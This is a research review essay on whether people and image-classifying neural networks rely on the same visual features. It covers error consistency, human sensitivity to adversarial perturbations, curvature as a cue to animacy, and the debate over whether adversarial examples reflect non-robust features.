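Unequal accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can be. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' tests, which used black silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75 per cent correct and the networks 54. Even if a network of average accuracy misclassified every image that a person of average accuracy did, its additional errors would limit $\kappa$ to about 0.56. If one observer makes no errors, $\kappa$ is zero whatever the other does. This happens with typical adversarial examples, which people classify correctly and the network doesn't. Error consistency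 is therefore useless for the faintly perturbed vases, and researchers apply it to images hard enough that people get some wrong.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so a person who calls a sheep a dog and a network that calls the same sheep a truck count as agreeing.

### How consistent are people and networks now?

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Consistency between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Any two networks were more consistent with each other than two people were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies, though *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*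 (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency to large differences in accuracy.

Scores have risen since then. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.28 for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large network, on a benchmark of 17 kinds of altered image. The previous record was 0.31, for Imagen, a network built to generate pictures. Blurring the images before showing them to OpenCLIP raised its score to 0.37. They report that this halved the remaining gap to the consistency between people, which would put the human score somewhere in the 0.40s. If two observers each misclassified 20 of 100 images, they would share about 4 of those errors by chance, 8 or 9 at a score of 0.28, about 10 at 0.37, and 11 or 12 at 0.45.

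Blurring raised the network's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 without changing its weights, so part of the earlier mismatch came from fine detail that the network used but people could make little use of in a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues find that the best amount of blur roughly matches the filtering done by human vision at such short exposures. This lends some support to Firestone's argument about static images, that a difference in eyesight can look like a difference in how people and networks recognise things. But matching people's accuracy also helps a network score well on error consistency, and blurring changes accuracy, so some of the rise may not reflect more similar features.

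Other recent figures are in the same range. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and networks. On a different set of images, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average of 0.489 between pairs of people, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The figure for people also depends on the type of damage, so there is no single human standard for a network to reach. According to *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), the figure is fairly even across mild distortions. Among severe ones, it drops most for pictures that have lost either their fine or their coarse detail.

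Small differences in $\kappa$ between networks mean little. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 images, a 95 per cent confidence interval for $\kappa$ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. When they reanalysed published results, they still found that gap, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

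### Foreseeing mistakes on ordinary photographs

Networks also make strange errors on unaltered photographs. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used "natural adversarial examples", ordinary photographs that mislead many networks. A network might label a bird casting a shadow "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella "broom".

In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In Experiments 2 to 4, they could also predict how the machines would misclassify them. They could still do this in Experiment 5, when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream instead of as a choice between two alternatives.

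The first experiment is the closest to an image-by-image comparison, since people had to separate the photographs on which networks fail from those on which they succeed. But people can do this well without using the same features as a network. A small, half-hidden bird in an odd pose is hard for almost any system to classify, and people can see that. Nartker and colleagues themselves suggest that people can intuit how difficult an image is to classify.

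Difficulty alone can't explain the next three experiments, because people can't predict the answer "sundial" just from knowing that a picture is hard. Nartker and colleagues likewise say that the ability to predict the answer goes beyond noticing that an image is an unusual example of its category. Participants must have noticed something the bird and its shadow have in common with a sundial. That could be quite specific, such as an upright object casting a shadow across a flat surface, or coarse, as when an umbrella and a broom are both made of straw.

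Unlike images made in deliberate attacks, these photographs were not optimised pixel by pixel, so the network's errors are less likely to depend on patterns too faint for people to see. The results suggest that people can often understand a network's ordinary mistakes, but are weaker evidence about whether people can understand the mistakes an attack produces.

### Images on a network's boundary

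A network's decision boundary is the set of images at which it switches from one label to another. If people switch labels at about the same place, they should disagree about how to label images on the boundary.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, tested this with handwritten digits. They generated the images with a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by gradually removing noise, and used classifiers to steer it in two ways. One method steered towards images that a single network would split evenly between two digits, such as 3 and 7. The other steered towards images that one network would confidently classify as a 3 and a second network would confidently classify as a 7. Participants answered "What number is this image?" with any digit from 0 to 9. After excluding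 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, or about six per image.

An image counted as a success if the two intended digits together got at least 80 per cent of the answers and each got at least 10 per cent. If the two digits together reached 80 per cent but one got less than 10, the image counted as a bias. Successes and biases together made up close to 80 per cent of the images. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a clear 3 that everybody reads as a 3 would count as a bias. The threshold for success is also low with six answers, since five people saying "3" and one saying "7" would meet it.

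Their other measure, the entropy of people's answers, is more persuasive. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the answers spread out, and it was clearly above zero for more than half of the images. With six answers per image, careless slips would have to affect about one answer in nine to produce any disagreement on half of the images. That is unlikely after the exclusions, so many of these images really did divide people.

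It is less clear whether the networks' boundaries explain why people find these pictures ambiguous. The diffusion model keeps its pictures close to real handwriting, and a realistic digit halfway between a 3 and a 7 will look ambiguous to most people, whatever features they use. The patterned fooling images had the same problem.

For individual images, the uncertainty of a network called VGG also barely predicted how much people would disagree. The rank correlation between the network's entropy and people's was only 0.08. After Wei and colleagues retrained the network on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back from training.

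That rise also shows that noise doesn't explain the 0.08. A noisy measurement can't correlate strongly with anything, and a correlation of 0.74 requires a reliability of at least about 0.55. Correcting 0.08 for that much noise gives no more than 0.11. A better explanation is that the method fixed the original network's uncertainty in advance. If the image generator has pushed a network towards near-certainty on some images and an even split on others, the network's entropy mostly reflects which method produced the image.

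The retrained network shows that a network can learn to predict from these images where people will disagree, but not that learning to read digits is enough to learn which digits people find ambiguous. Retraining on each participant's own answers improved the predictions further for 241 of the 246 participants, so some of the disagreement between people is stable and predictable. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applied the same approach to faces and reports that people also disagree about expressions that are ambiguous to networks.

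### Difficulty and edges

Even a high correlation would leave open what people and the network have in common. One possibility is difficulty. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that the error consistency between a network and a group of people comes very close to

$$\kappa = \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(m,p)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $m$ is 1 if the network classifies an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the share of people who classify it correctly, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the network tends to succeed on the images that most people get right. So a network scores above zero simply by failing on images that people find hard. If some pictures are dark and blurred and others are sharp and well lit, two systems that have no features in common will both fail on the dark ones. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly treat similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy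 but not sufficient. They compare two sorting programs that work in quite different ways and always produce the same list.

Difficulty matters less for the perturbed vases, because neither picture of the vase is the right answer to a question about cats. But people could be responding to a coarse cue, such as stronger edges. In a fifth experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 people to choose between two versions of a photograph perturbed towards the same category, one made with self-attention networks and one with convolutional networks. People tended to choose the self-attention version, whose perturbations contained more edges. Across 415 pairs, their preference had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the difference in edge strength.

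That correlation is about as large as two of the three correlations with a network. It comes from a program that only counts edges, and the count is the same whether the question is about cats or bottles. The experiments differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, and an edge might help because it falls where a cat's ear would be. But correlations of this size evidently don't require a category-specific cue.

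Researchers could check how much of the network's correlation remains among pairs with similar edge strength. Suppose that the correlation of 0.16 also held in Experiment 4, and that the network's bias had a correlation of 0.5 with edge strength, which is an invented figure. The standard formula for a partial correlation would then reduce the 0.18 between people and the network to

$$\frac{0.18 - 0.16 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.16^2)(1-0.5^2)}} \approx 0.12$$

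Edges would have accounted for about a third of the relationship. The remaining 0.12 might reflect something specific to cats, or another coarse cue that nobody had measured, such as curvature.

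## Are people only telling organic shapes from angular ones?

Animals and manufactured things differ in curvature. A cat has hardly any straight lines or square corners, while a truck has many. A perturbation towards "cat" might therefore add soft, curved forms to a photograph of an omelette, and one towards "truck" might add straight edges. A participant who noticed only that one omelette looked slightly more organic and the other slightly more angular could correctly pick the more cat-like one without detecting anything that separates a cat from a sheep.

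This hypothesis requires that people link curves with animals strongly enough to act on a faint cue, and that the attacks add the right kind of shape. There is good evidence about people but much less about the attacks, because Veerabadran and colleagues counted the edges in some of their perturbations without separating curved edges from straight ones.

### How much curvier are animals?

Yetter, Robert and colleagues measured curvature in 500 photographs of animals and 500 of inanimate things such as tools, vehicles and rocks (*Curvilinear features are important for animate/inanimate categorization in macaques*, 2021). Their program compares each part of a picture with 120 small curved templates, which vary in size, orientation and sharpness of bend, and with 24 straight ones. At each point, it records how well the best curved template fits, or zero if a straight one fits better. The picture's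 curvature score is the average of these values.

The animals scored higher on curvature and lower on a similar measure of straightness. Both differences were reliable but small. A rough conversion from the test statistics suggests that a randomly chosen animal would be more curved than a randomly chosen object about 55 per cent of the time, and less straight-edged about 60 per cent.

People may see a larger difference, because programs measure curvature rather badly. *Quantifying the role of perceived curvature* reports people's curvature ratings for nearly 28,000 photographs. The ratings were very reliable (0.93) but correlated only weakly with two computed measures (0.27 and 0.30), which also correlated weakly with each other (0.22).

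### Textures that nobody can name

In *Mid-level perceptual features contain early cues to animacy*, Long, Störmer and Alvarez (2017) tested whether people use such differences. They turned photographs of animals and objects into "texforms". A program measures statistics such as brightness and contrast in many small windows of a photograph, then adjusts random noise until the corresponding windows in the noise have the same statistics. A texform keeps the object's coarse form, its curves and straight edges and some of its texture, but people can't tell what it shows.

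People find an animal faster among objects than among other animals, and this advantage remained when every picture was a texform. How curved the texforms looked explained part of the advantage, and people also relied on that curvature to sort the texforms into animals and objects. In the visual areas that support recognition, texforms of animals and objects produced the same large-scale pattern of responses as recognisable pictures (Long, Yu and Konkle, 2018, *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*).

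In *Bottom-up processing of curvilinear visual features is sufficient for animate/inanimate object categorization*, Zachariou, Del Giacco and colleagues (2018) suspected that people had used reasoning to sort the texforms. Participants knew that the texforms came from scrambled images of animals and objects, and many of the object texforms looked rectangular. A rectangular shape is unlikely to be an animal, so people could sort these correctly without any special sensitivity to curves.

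They therefore used a program that matches statistics over the whole picture rather than within separate windows. This destroys the overall shape and leaves something like patterned fabric. They picked 29 animals and 29 objects with similar average curvature and straightness, and told 20 participants that the textures were abstract art. Each participant sorted every texture eight times without feedback, and half of the presentations were mirrored and upside down.

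Participants were right 54.6 per cent of the time, where chance was 50. Thirteen of the 20 were reliably above chance, four were at chance and three were reliably below it. The more curved a texture was, the more often people called it an animal. So they were more accurate on curvier textures when the textures were made from animals (a partial correlation of 0.41) and less accurate when they were made from objects (−0.51). Straightness did not predict accuracy.

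Zachariou and colleagues conclude that people sorted the textures by their curved features, but they had matched the animal and object textures for curvature, so this can be only part of the explanation. Suppose half of each set is very curved, and people call very curved textures animals 60 per cent of the time and less curved ones 40 per cent of the time. They will then call half of the animals and half of the objects animals, which is 50 per cent accuracy. The average curvature was slightly higher for animals (0.94) than for objects (0.90), but a gap that small could hardly produce much of the 4.6 points. Some other property of the textures probably helped. One hint is that people did best on dangerous animals, such as the scorpion and the shark, even when the researchers controlled for curvature. But this finding was unexpected and came from a small set of animals, so it may not hold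 up.

The useful result for the perturbed omelettes is that people treated curves as a sign of an animal even in a set of textures where average curvature was almost no help. They also had little insight into their judgements. They were no more accurate when they were more confident, and the textures they felt more confident about were not classified more accurately. Elsayed and Mozer describe people's choices between perturbed photographs in much the same way, as judgements based on signals too weak for people to feel sure of.

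Yetter and colleagues then showed that the tendency doesn't depend on words or on beliefs about art. They trained three macaques on 40 photographs to release a bar early for animals and late for other things. They tested the monkeys on 1,000 new photographs, then on textures made from those photographs. The monkeys were right on 64, 59 and 60 per cent of the textures. They received a reward for each correct answer but didn't improve during the test, so they had apparently carried over what they had learned from photographs. Again, curvature helped them on the animal textures and hurt them on the others. The monkeys did better than the human participants, perhaps because the two sets weren't matched for curvature this time, or because the monkeys had trained with rewards.

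### Fifty-two per cent from a coarse cue

Experiment 4 of Veerabadran and colleagues is unusually open to this explanation because all four of its category pairs (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock) combined an animal with an artefact. The experiment used nine broad categories, of which five were animals (sheep, dog, cat, elephant and bird) and four were artefacts (chair, bottle, truck and clock). Of the 36 possible pairs, 16 would have combined two animals or two artefacts.

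Imagine a participant who can detect only organic or angular form. On 4 per cent of trials, the difference between the two omelettes is clear enough for her to notice, and she answers correctly. On the other 96 per cent, she guesses. The share of her choices that follow the attack is then

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.5 = 0.52$$

Veerabadran and colleagues found this rate at the lowest perturbation limit. If each person saw 24 pairs at that limit, she would need to notice the difference in about one of them. To reach the average of about 56 per cent over all four limits, she would need to notice it on 12 per cent of trials. If her impression of organic form was right only three times out of four, she would need to notice the difference twice as often in both cases.

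Asking opposite questions cancels out a general preference for one picture, but it does not rule out this strategy. Our participant looks for curves when asked about cats and for straight edges when asked about trucks. She picks the cat-perturbed omelette 52 per cent of the time for the cat question and 48 per cent for the truck question, so her perceptual bias is 2 percentage points, the same as if she had detected a cat.

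The calculation shows that a coarse cue would be enough to produce this score, but it doesn't show that people used one. A participant who detected something specific to cats on 4 per cent of trials would get the same score.

The texture experiment gives a rough idea of whether people are sensitive enough to such cues. Zachariou and colleagues report an average sensitivity, or $d'$, of 0.22, where zero means guessing. Researchers can use $d'$ to compare different kinds of task. A 56 per cent success rate in choosing between two pictures corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.21, and 52 per cent to about 0.07. So people's sensitivity to animal textures is about as large as the effect we are trying to explain.

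The comparison supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The textures filled the picture at full contrast, whereas the perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255, on top of a photograph of something else. If people reach only 0.22 with the full-contrast textures, we might expect much less with the faint perturbations. But Zachariou and colleagues had removed most of the average difference in curvature, and nothing requires an attack to do that. An attack may exaggerate whatever distinguishes cats from trucks.

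The existing data could test the hypothesis a little further, because people's bias differed reliably between the four pairs. If people were responding to organic and angular shapes, the bias should be larger for pairs that differ more in this respect. Trucks and many chairs have a lot of straight edges, but clocks are often round and bottles have curved shoulders. The bias should therefore be larger for cat and truck and for sheep and chair than for elephant and clock or dog and bottle. Four pairs are too few to settle the question, but the opposite order would count against the hypothesis.

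Besides telling animals from artefacts, people can distinguish pictures of big things from pictures of small things when only some simple visual features remain, according to evidence cited in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*. Three of the pairs also differ in size, most obviously elephant and clock. People could therefore use size as an extra cue within a pair, but it can't replace curvature as a single rule for all the pairs, because the elephant is bigger than the clock and the cat is smaller than the truck.

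### Curves in a mirror

Experiment 3 compared a perturbation towards one category with the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Participants reliably preferred the unmirrored version. Mirroring doesn't change how curved or straight the lines are, so if participants had judged only how much curvature each perturbation contained, they would have picked each version half the time.

This excludes the simplest form of the organic-or-angular explanation, in which an attack towards "cat" scatters curved marks over the picture and people respond to how many there are. It does not exclude a version that depends on where the marks fall. Suppose a photograph shows a window on the left, and the perturbation softens its square corners. When the perturbation is mirrored, the same marks fall on a blank wall on the right, and the corners stay sharp. Both perturbations contain the same curves, but the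 picture with the original one looks rounder.

The researchers could check this by measuring the curvature of the finished pictures instead of the perturbations, and testing whether differences in curvature predict people's choices. They would need both human ratings of curvature and a program's measurements, since the two agree so poorly.

People also followed the attack for "bottle", one of the four categories in Experiment 3. A participant who always picked the more organic picture would probably not have done well in all four categories, because she would have needed a different rule for bottles.

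### Both answers are animals

The best existing evidence against the hypothesis comes from trials in which Elsayed and colleagues showed people a perturbed image of an aeroplane and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the animal that the attack targeted more often than chance. Because both animals are organic, some of the effect must come from something finer than the difference between animals and artefacts, at least in those conditions.

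Those perturbations were much stronger, though, with a limit of 40 levels, and people saw them only briefly. Elsayed and Mozer distinguish earlier research on large perturbations, which may provide clear shape cues, from their later work on subtle ones. At 40 levels, an attack may draw enough of an ear or a muzzle for people to notice, while at two levels it may only shift the balance between curves and straight lines. The experiments with faint perturbations, unlimited viewing time and opposite questions have paired an animal with an artefact.

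Comparing two animals also doesn't remove every coarse cue. Cats tend to have pointed ears and short faces, while many dogs have hanging ears and long faces, so an attack could favour one animal by adding pointed or drooping shapes. Of the three pairs, the effect was largest for spiders and snakes, which differ greatly in outline, and smallest for broccoli and cabbage, which are both green, rounded and leafy. That order fits a reliance on coarse form, though three pairs could easily fall into it by chance.

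### Animals without the curves

People can also tell animals from objects when curvature offers little or no help. *Animate monitoring is not uniform* describes an experiment that matched animals and tools in overall image statistics by including round and elongated examples of both. People still detected the animals faster. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen closely matched animals and inanimate objects for shape and still found brain regions that responded more strongly to one or the other.

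Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, matched their images more closely. They used a diffusion model to make "visual anagrams", single images that look like one thing upright and another when rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot or an elephant that becomes a sofa. Rotating an image moves its curves but doesn't add or remove any.

In their search experiments, people looked for a target among other anagrams. They were between 76 and 124 milliseconds faster when the target was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when everything on the screen was of one kind. Both conditions used the same images and differed only in how the researchers had rotated them. The advantage disappeared when participants searched through blank silhouettes of the anagrams, so rotation alone did not produce it. It also disappeared when written words replaced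 the pictures. In two memory experiments, people were about 4 percentage points better at noticing that a rabbit had changed into a boot than that it had changed into a dog.

eLife's assessment, published with *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, called the evidence solid but said that the central claim should be tempered, because cues in the arrangement of an object's parts might remain. That seems fair. A dog has its head at one end and its legs underneath, and turning the picture changes where those parts appear even though the curves are the same.

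These results make it unlikely that people see something as an animal based on curvature alone. But they don't support the stronger reading of Experiment 4, because people can name the dog in the anagram but don't see a cat in the omelette. Someone who has recognised a dog can use everything that makes it look like a dog, while someone comparing two omelettes may have no better cue than curves.

### The version with stronger edges

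Experiment 5 is relevant to a different coarse cue. People compared attacks from self-attention networks with attacks from convolutional networks on the same photograph. Both attacks targeted the same class (cat, dog, bird or bottle), with a perturbation limit of 16. The two kinds of network had been trained on the same images and were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.6 and 86.3 per cent.

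Participants preferred the self-attention version about 60 to 63 per cent of the time, if the published interval measures the distance from 50 per cent, as it seems to elsewhere in the paper. The researchers found no good evidence that the two kinds of picture differed in brightness or contrast. But the self-attention perturbations looked more structured and tended to follow edges already in the photograph.

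To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation with a filter that removes noise but keeps strong edges, ran a standard edge detector over it, and counted the edge segments. The self-attention perturbations clearly had more. But edge strength had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's choices (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25), so it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in those choices.

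The overall preference is oddly large. In a version of Experiment 4 with the same two kinds of network, the bias was 2.5 percentage points for self-attention and 1.5 for convolution, and the difference was not statistically reliable. If those biases reflect how much "cat" each attack adds, the self-attention version should have only a slight advantage in a direct comparison. Even if the stronger perturbations in Experiment 5 made that advantage several times larger, more than 10 percentage points would be too large to explain this way.

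More likely, people preferred the self-attention version for reasons that had little to do with the category. Experiment 5 had no opposite question, so nothing cancelled out a general preference for pictures with clearer structure. Someone who has to find a cat in one of two omelette pictures may well choose the only one with definite lines, and would do the same if asked to find a bottle.

Experiment 5 therefore doesn't show whether people distinguish organic from angular form, since it counted curved and straight edges together. It does suggest that people use a coarse property of the picture to answer a question about a category when they have no better evidence. The researchers could learn more from the same pictures by counting curved and straight edges separately. If the organic-or-angular explanation is right, extra curved edges should raise the preference more when the question is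 about cats, dogs or birds than when it is about bottles.

### Shape, texture and curvature

Veerabadran and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that self-attention networks are closer to human perception because they rely more on shape. This draws on a 2019 result from Geirhos and colleagues. According to *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision* (Zaidi and Kar, 2024), they showed that people favour shape over texture when recognising objects, unlike convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The usual test uses pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a bottle filled with cat fur. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that match the outline.

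On such pictures, the self-attention networks in Experiment 5 had a shape bias of 46.9 per cent and the convolutional ones 41.7 per cent. Both figures are below half, so both kinds of network followed texture more often than shape, and they differed by only about 5 percentage points. The comparison also covers just two sets of networks, which differed in design, in how well they coped with noisy images and in the edges that attacks on them produced, so we can't say which of these differences people were responding to.

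A network with a low shape bias can still respond to curves. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, make a claim about global shape, the outline of the whole object. A network could be insensitive to that outline and still respond to short stretches of curved edge. The textures from Zachariou and colleagues had no global shape, yet some had much more curvature than others. In the conflict test, a preference for curved local patterns might well count as a preference for texture.

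People's preference for shape also helps them little with a perturbed omelette, because both pictures show the same omelette with practically the same outline and differ only in small local changes. The experiments with textures suggest that people rely on local properties such as curvature when they have no useful shape to go on. So people and networks can disagree about a bottle made of fur, where the outline is clear, and still respond to the same local cue in the omelettes.

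### An experiment that could decide

The missing test would combine Experiment 4's faint perturbations and opposite questions with pairs of categories that share coarse cues. The table gives an example of each kind of pair.

| | Similar curvature | Different curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals | cat and dog | spider and snake |
| An animal and an artefact | sea lion and teapot | cat and truck |

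If people use only curvature, they should follow the attack for the pairs on the right and score 50 per cent for those on the left. If they instead use some other general sign of an animal, like whatever helped participants with the matched textures, they should also succeed with the sea lion and the teapot. Only a cue that separates one animal from another would produce an effect for the cat and the dog. That effect might be smaller than the one for the cat and the truck, because the choice is harder.

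These examples are guesses, and researchers would have to choose the real pairs from measurements. Computed curvature alone would not be enough, because it has a correlation of 0.3 with what people see, and matching categories on it would leave most of the visible difference. People should rate ordinary photographs of each category. Other people should rate the perturbed pictures, because an attack could exaggerate a small difference between two similar categories.

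Researchers would need to match other cues besides curvature. In *Perceiving animacy from shape* (2017), ratings of 22 shape features predicted whether people would see an unfamiliar object as an animal, and animals tended to be rated as highly symmetrical. Edge strength would also need matching, given Experiment 5. A critic could always propose another coarse cue, but each cue researchers match makes the remaining explanation more specific to cats.

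They could go further by using the idea behind the anagrams and searching for a single perturbation that makes networks label the omelette "cat" when the perturbation is added as is and "dog" when it is mirrored first. Both versions of the perturbation would contain the same curves and edges, and unlike in Experiment 3, the attack would have fitted both to the photograph. Such perturbations may be impossible to find at very low limits, and the pictures could still differ in curvature where the marks meet the photograph. But they would match much more closely than pictures from two separate attacks.

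A study of 400 people making 96 choices each would be large enough. Guessing would almost always give a rate within half a percentage point of 50 per cent, so a rate of 51 per cent for cat and dog would stand out clearly, even though that effect is half the size of the smallest one in Experiment 4. If people stayed at 50 per cent for cat and dog while the same people reached 52 or more for cat and truck, we could conclude that most of the original effect came from coarse cues.

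### A coarse cue can still be shared

Even with such a result, the agreement between people and networks would be real. Veerabadran and colleagues chose each change to a pixel because it raised the networks' score for the target class. If the changes towards "cat" turn out to be more curved than the changes towards "truck", the most likely reason is that curves raise the score for "cat". People and networks would then both be treating curves as evidence of a cat. That would be sensible for both to learn, since animals are more curved than man-made objects in the photographs that networks train on and in the world that people see.

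Some independent evidence suggests that networks respond to curvature as the brain does. In people, a brain region that responds preferentially to faces also responds more to curved textures and objects than to straight-edged ones, and a region that responds preferentially to places shows the opposite pattern. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports similar curvature preferences in the features of networks. In the brain, these preferences did not appear reliably for plain arrays of circles and diamonds, so the cue is probably more complex than roundness.

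The researchers attribute the agreement to subtle "higher-order statistics of natural images" that affect both people and networks. The balance of curved and straight edges could be one of these statistics, so their conclusion doesn't rule out that people are only telling organic shapes from angular ones.

But the networks must use more than curvature, because a perturbation that only made the omelette look more organic would have moved it towards "dog" as well as "cat". The cat-and-dog test would show whether people respond to whatever else the perturbation adds.

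## When is a shared cue the same feature?

Suppose a perturbation towards "cat" adds curves to a photograph, and the curves both raise a network's score for "cat" and make people choose the picture as the more cat-like one. Whether people and the network use the same feature depends on what "feature" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and an experiment can provide evidence that a feature is shared in one sense but not in the others.

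The word "feature" can mean three different things. The first is a pattern in images that predicts a category. Square corners are more common in pictures of trucks than in pictures of cats, so they are a feature in this sense even if nobody ever looks at them. The second is a pattern that an observer's choices depend on. If rounding off a truck's corners makes an observer less likely to call it a truck, then corners are a feature for that observer. The third is an internal representation, meaning whatever a brain or a program uses to register the corners and pass the information on.

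Suppose two programs sort pictures into cats and trucks by counting corners, and both answer "truck" if they count more than 20. One keeps only a running total. The other maps where the corners are and then counts the marks on the map. They will agree on every picture, including every adversarial one, because both answers depend only on the number of corners. But only the program with the map has the information needed to work out that four of the corners form a window. We can't detect this difference from their answers, however many pictures we use.

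The forced-choice experiments therefore show at most what people's and networks' choices depend on. But much of the argument about adversarial examples has been about whether the patterns networks use predict anything.

### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number, such as how furry the image is. They scale the numbers so that they average zero over all images and have a variance of 1. If the label $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when, for some $\rho > 0$,

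$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images. In other words, cats tend to get positive numbers and dogs negative ones. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may make, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

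Suppose a measure of how pointed the ears are averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by at most 0.1. In the worst case it still averages 0.7 in the right direction, so it is robust. A measure of some faint texture averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, so it is useful too. But it is non-robust, because an attack can shift it by 1, making it average 0.5 in the wrong direction.

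Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is an ear or a faint texture. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is why networks are so easy to attack. The network has learned a pattern that really does predict the label "cat", and the attacker changes that pattern without changing anything a person would notice.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but its definition of non-robust features doesn't imply that people can't understand them. The definition depends on how far an attacker may change an image, not on what people can see. An attack could easily reverse a pattern that is faint but still visible to people.

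### Dogs labelled "frog"

To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Attack each training photograph so that the network gives it a chosen wrong label.
3. Relabel the photograph with that wrong label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on nothing but these attacked and relabelled photographs.
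5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the wrong labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as always perturbing images of dogs towards "frog". The perturbations for CIFAR-10 were small, about two levels per pixel value if spread evenly, so to a person the second training set looks like dogs labelled "frog" and similar mistakes. A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong.

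| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| correct, with unaltered photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| wrong, chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The visible content of the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, so the new network could beat 10 per cent only if the faint changes towards "frog" contained something that real frogs also have.

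Networks with different designs seem to rely on some of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that learned most from these photographs.

A human version of the experiment would be a good test of whether people's choices depend on these patterns too. Researchers could teach people two made-up words using only perturbed images of vases, "dax" for those perturbed towards "cat" and "wug" for those perturbed towards "truck". They would then show participants ordinary photographs of cats and trucks and ask which are daxes. If people chose cats more often than trucks, they must have picked up something that the perturbations share with real cats. Nobody would have mentioned cats during training, so participants couldn't have reached the answer by thinking about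 what cats look like. But perturbations affect people so little that most participants would probably learn nothing.

### Attacks that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiment, with the researchers' replies. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no such useful patterns. At each step, his method changes the picture to move the attacked network towards the wrong label and ten other networks towards the right one. This should leave only changes that exploit quirks of the attacked network.

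With a perturbation limit of 8, this attack succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on its target, but only 0.8 per cent of the examples misled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 per cent for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. A new network trained on ordinary attacks classified 23.7 per cent of normal photographs correctly. One trained on his attacks classified 2.5 per cent correctly and gave 75.9 per cent the label that the rule assigned to their visible content, such as "frog" for a dog.

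Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They think Nakkiran's result supports their view, because the attacks that failed to transfer were also the ones a new network learned nothing from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that directly use non-robust features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

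The distinction suggests an experiment with people. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together to look for perturbations that would also affect people, whereas Nakkiran looked for perturbations that exploit the quirks of a single network. Researchers could repeat the vase experiment, with its opposite questions about cats and trucks, using Nakkiran's kind of perturbation. If people's bias came from patterns that networks share, it should disappear. If it stayed the same, people would have to be responding to something that even these perturbations add, and similarity between the features of people and networks would be a poor explanation of the bias.

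Nakkiran also shows that a network can rely on an obvious, reliable cue and still be easy to attack. He made images that were either all black or all white, added a little random noise to the pixels, and deliberately mislabelled one in ten. Overall brightness separates the black images from the white ones perfectly, even when pixels change by almost half the range from black to white. After a single pass through the training images, the network was robust. Once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of about one level on the 0-to-255 scale flipped its answer for almost every test image.

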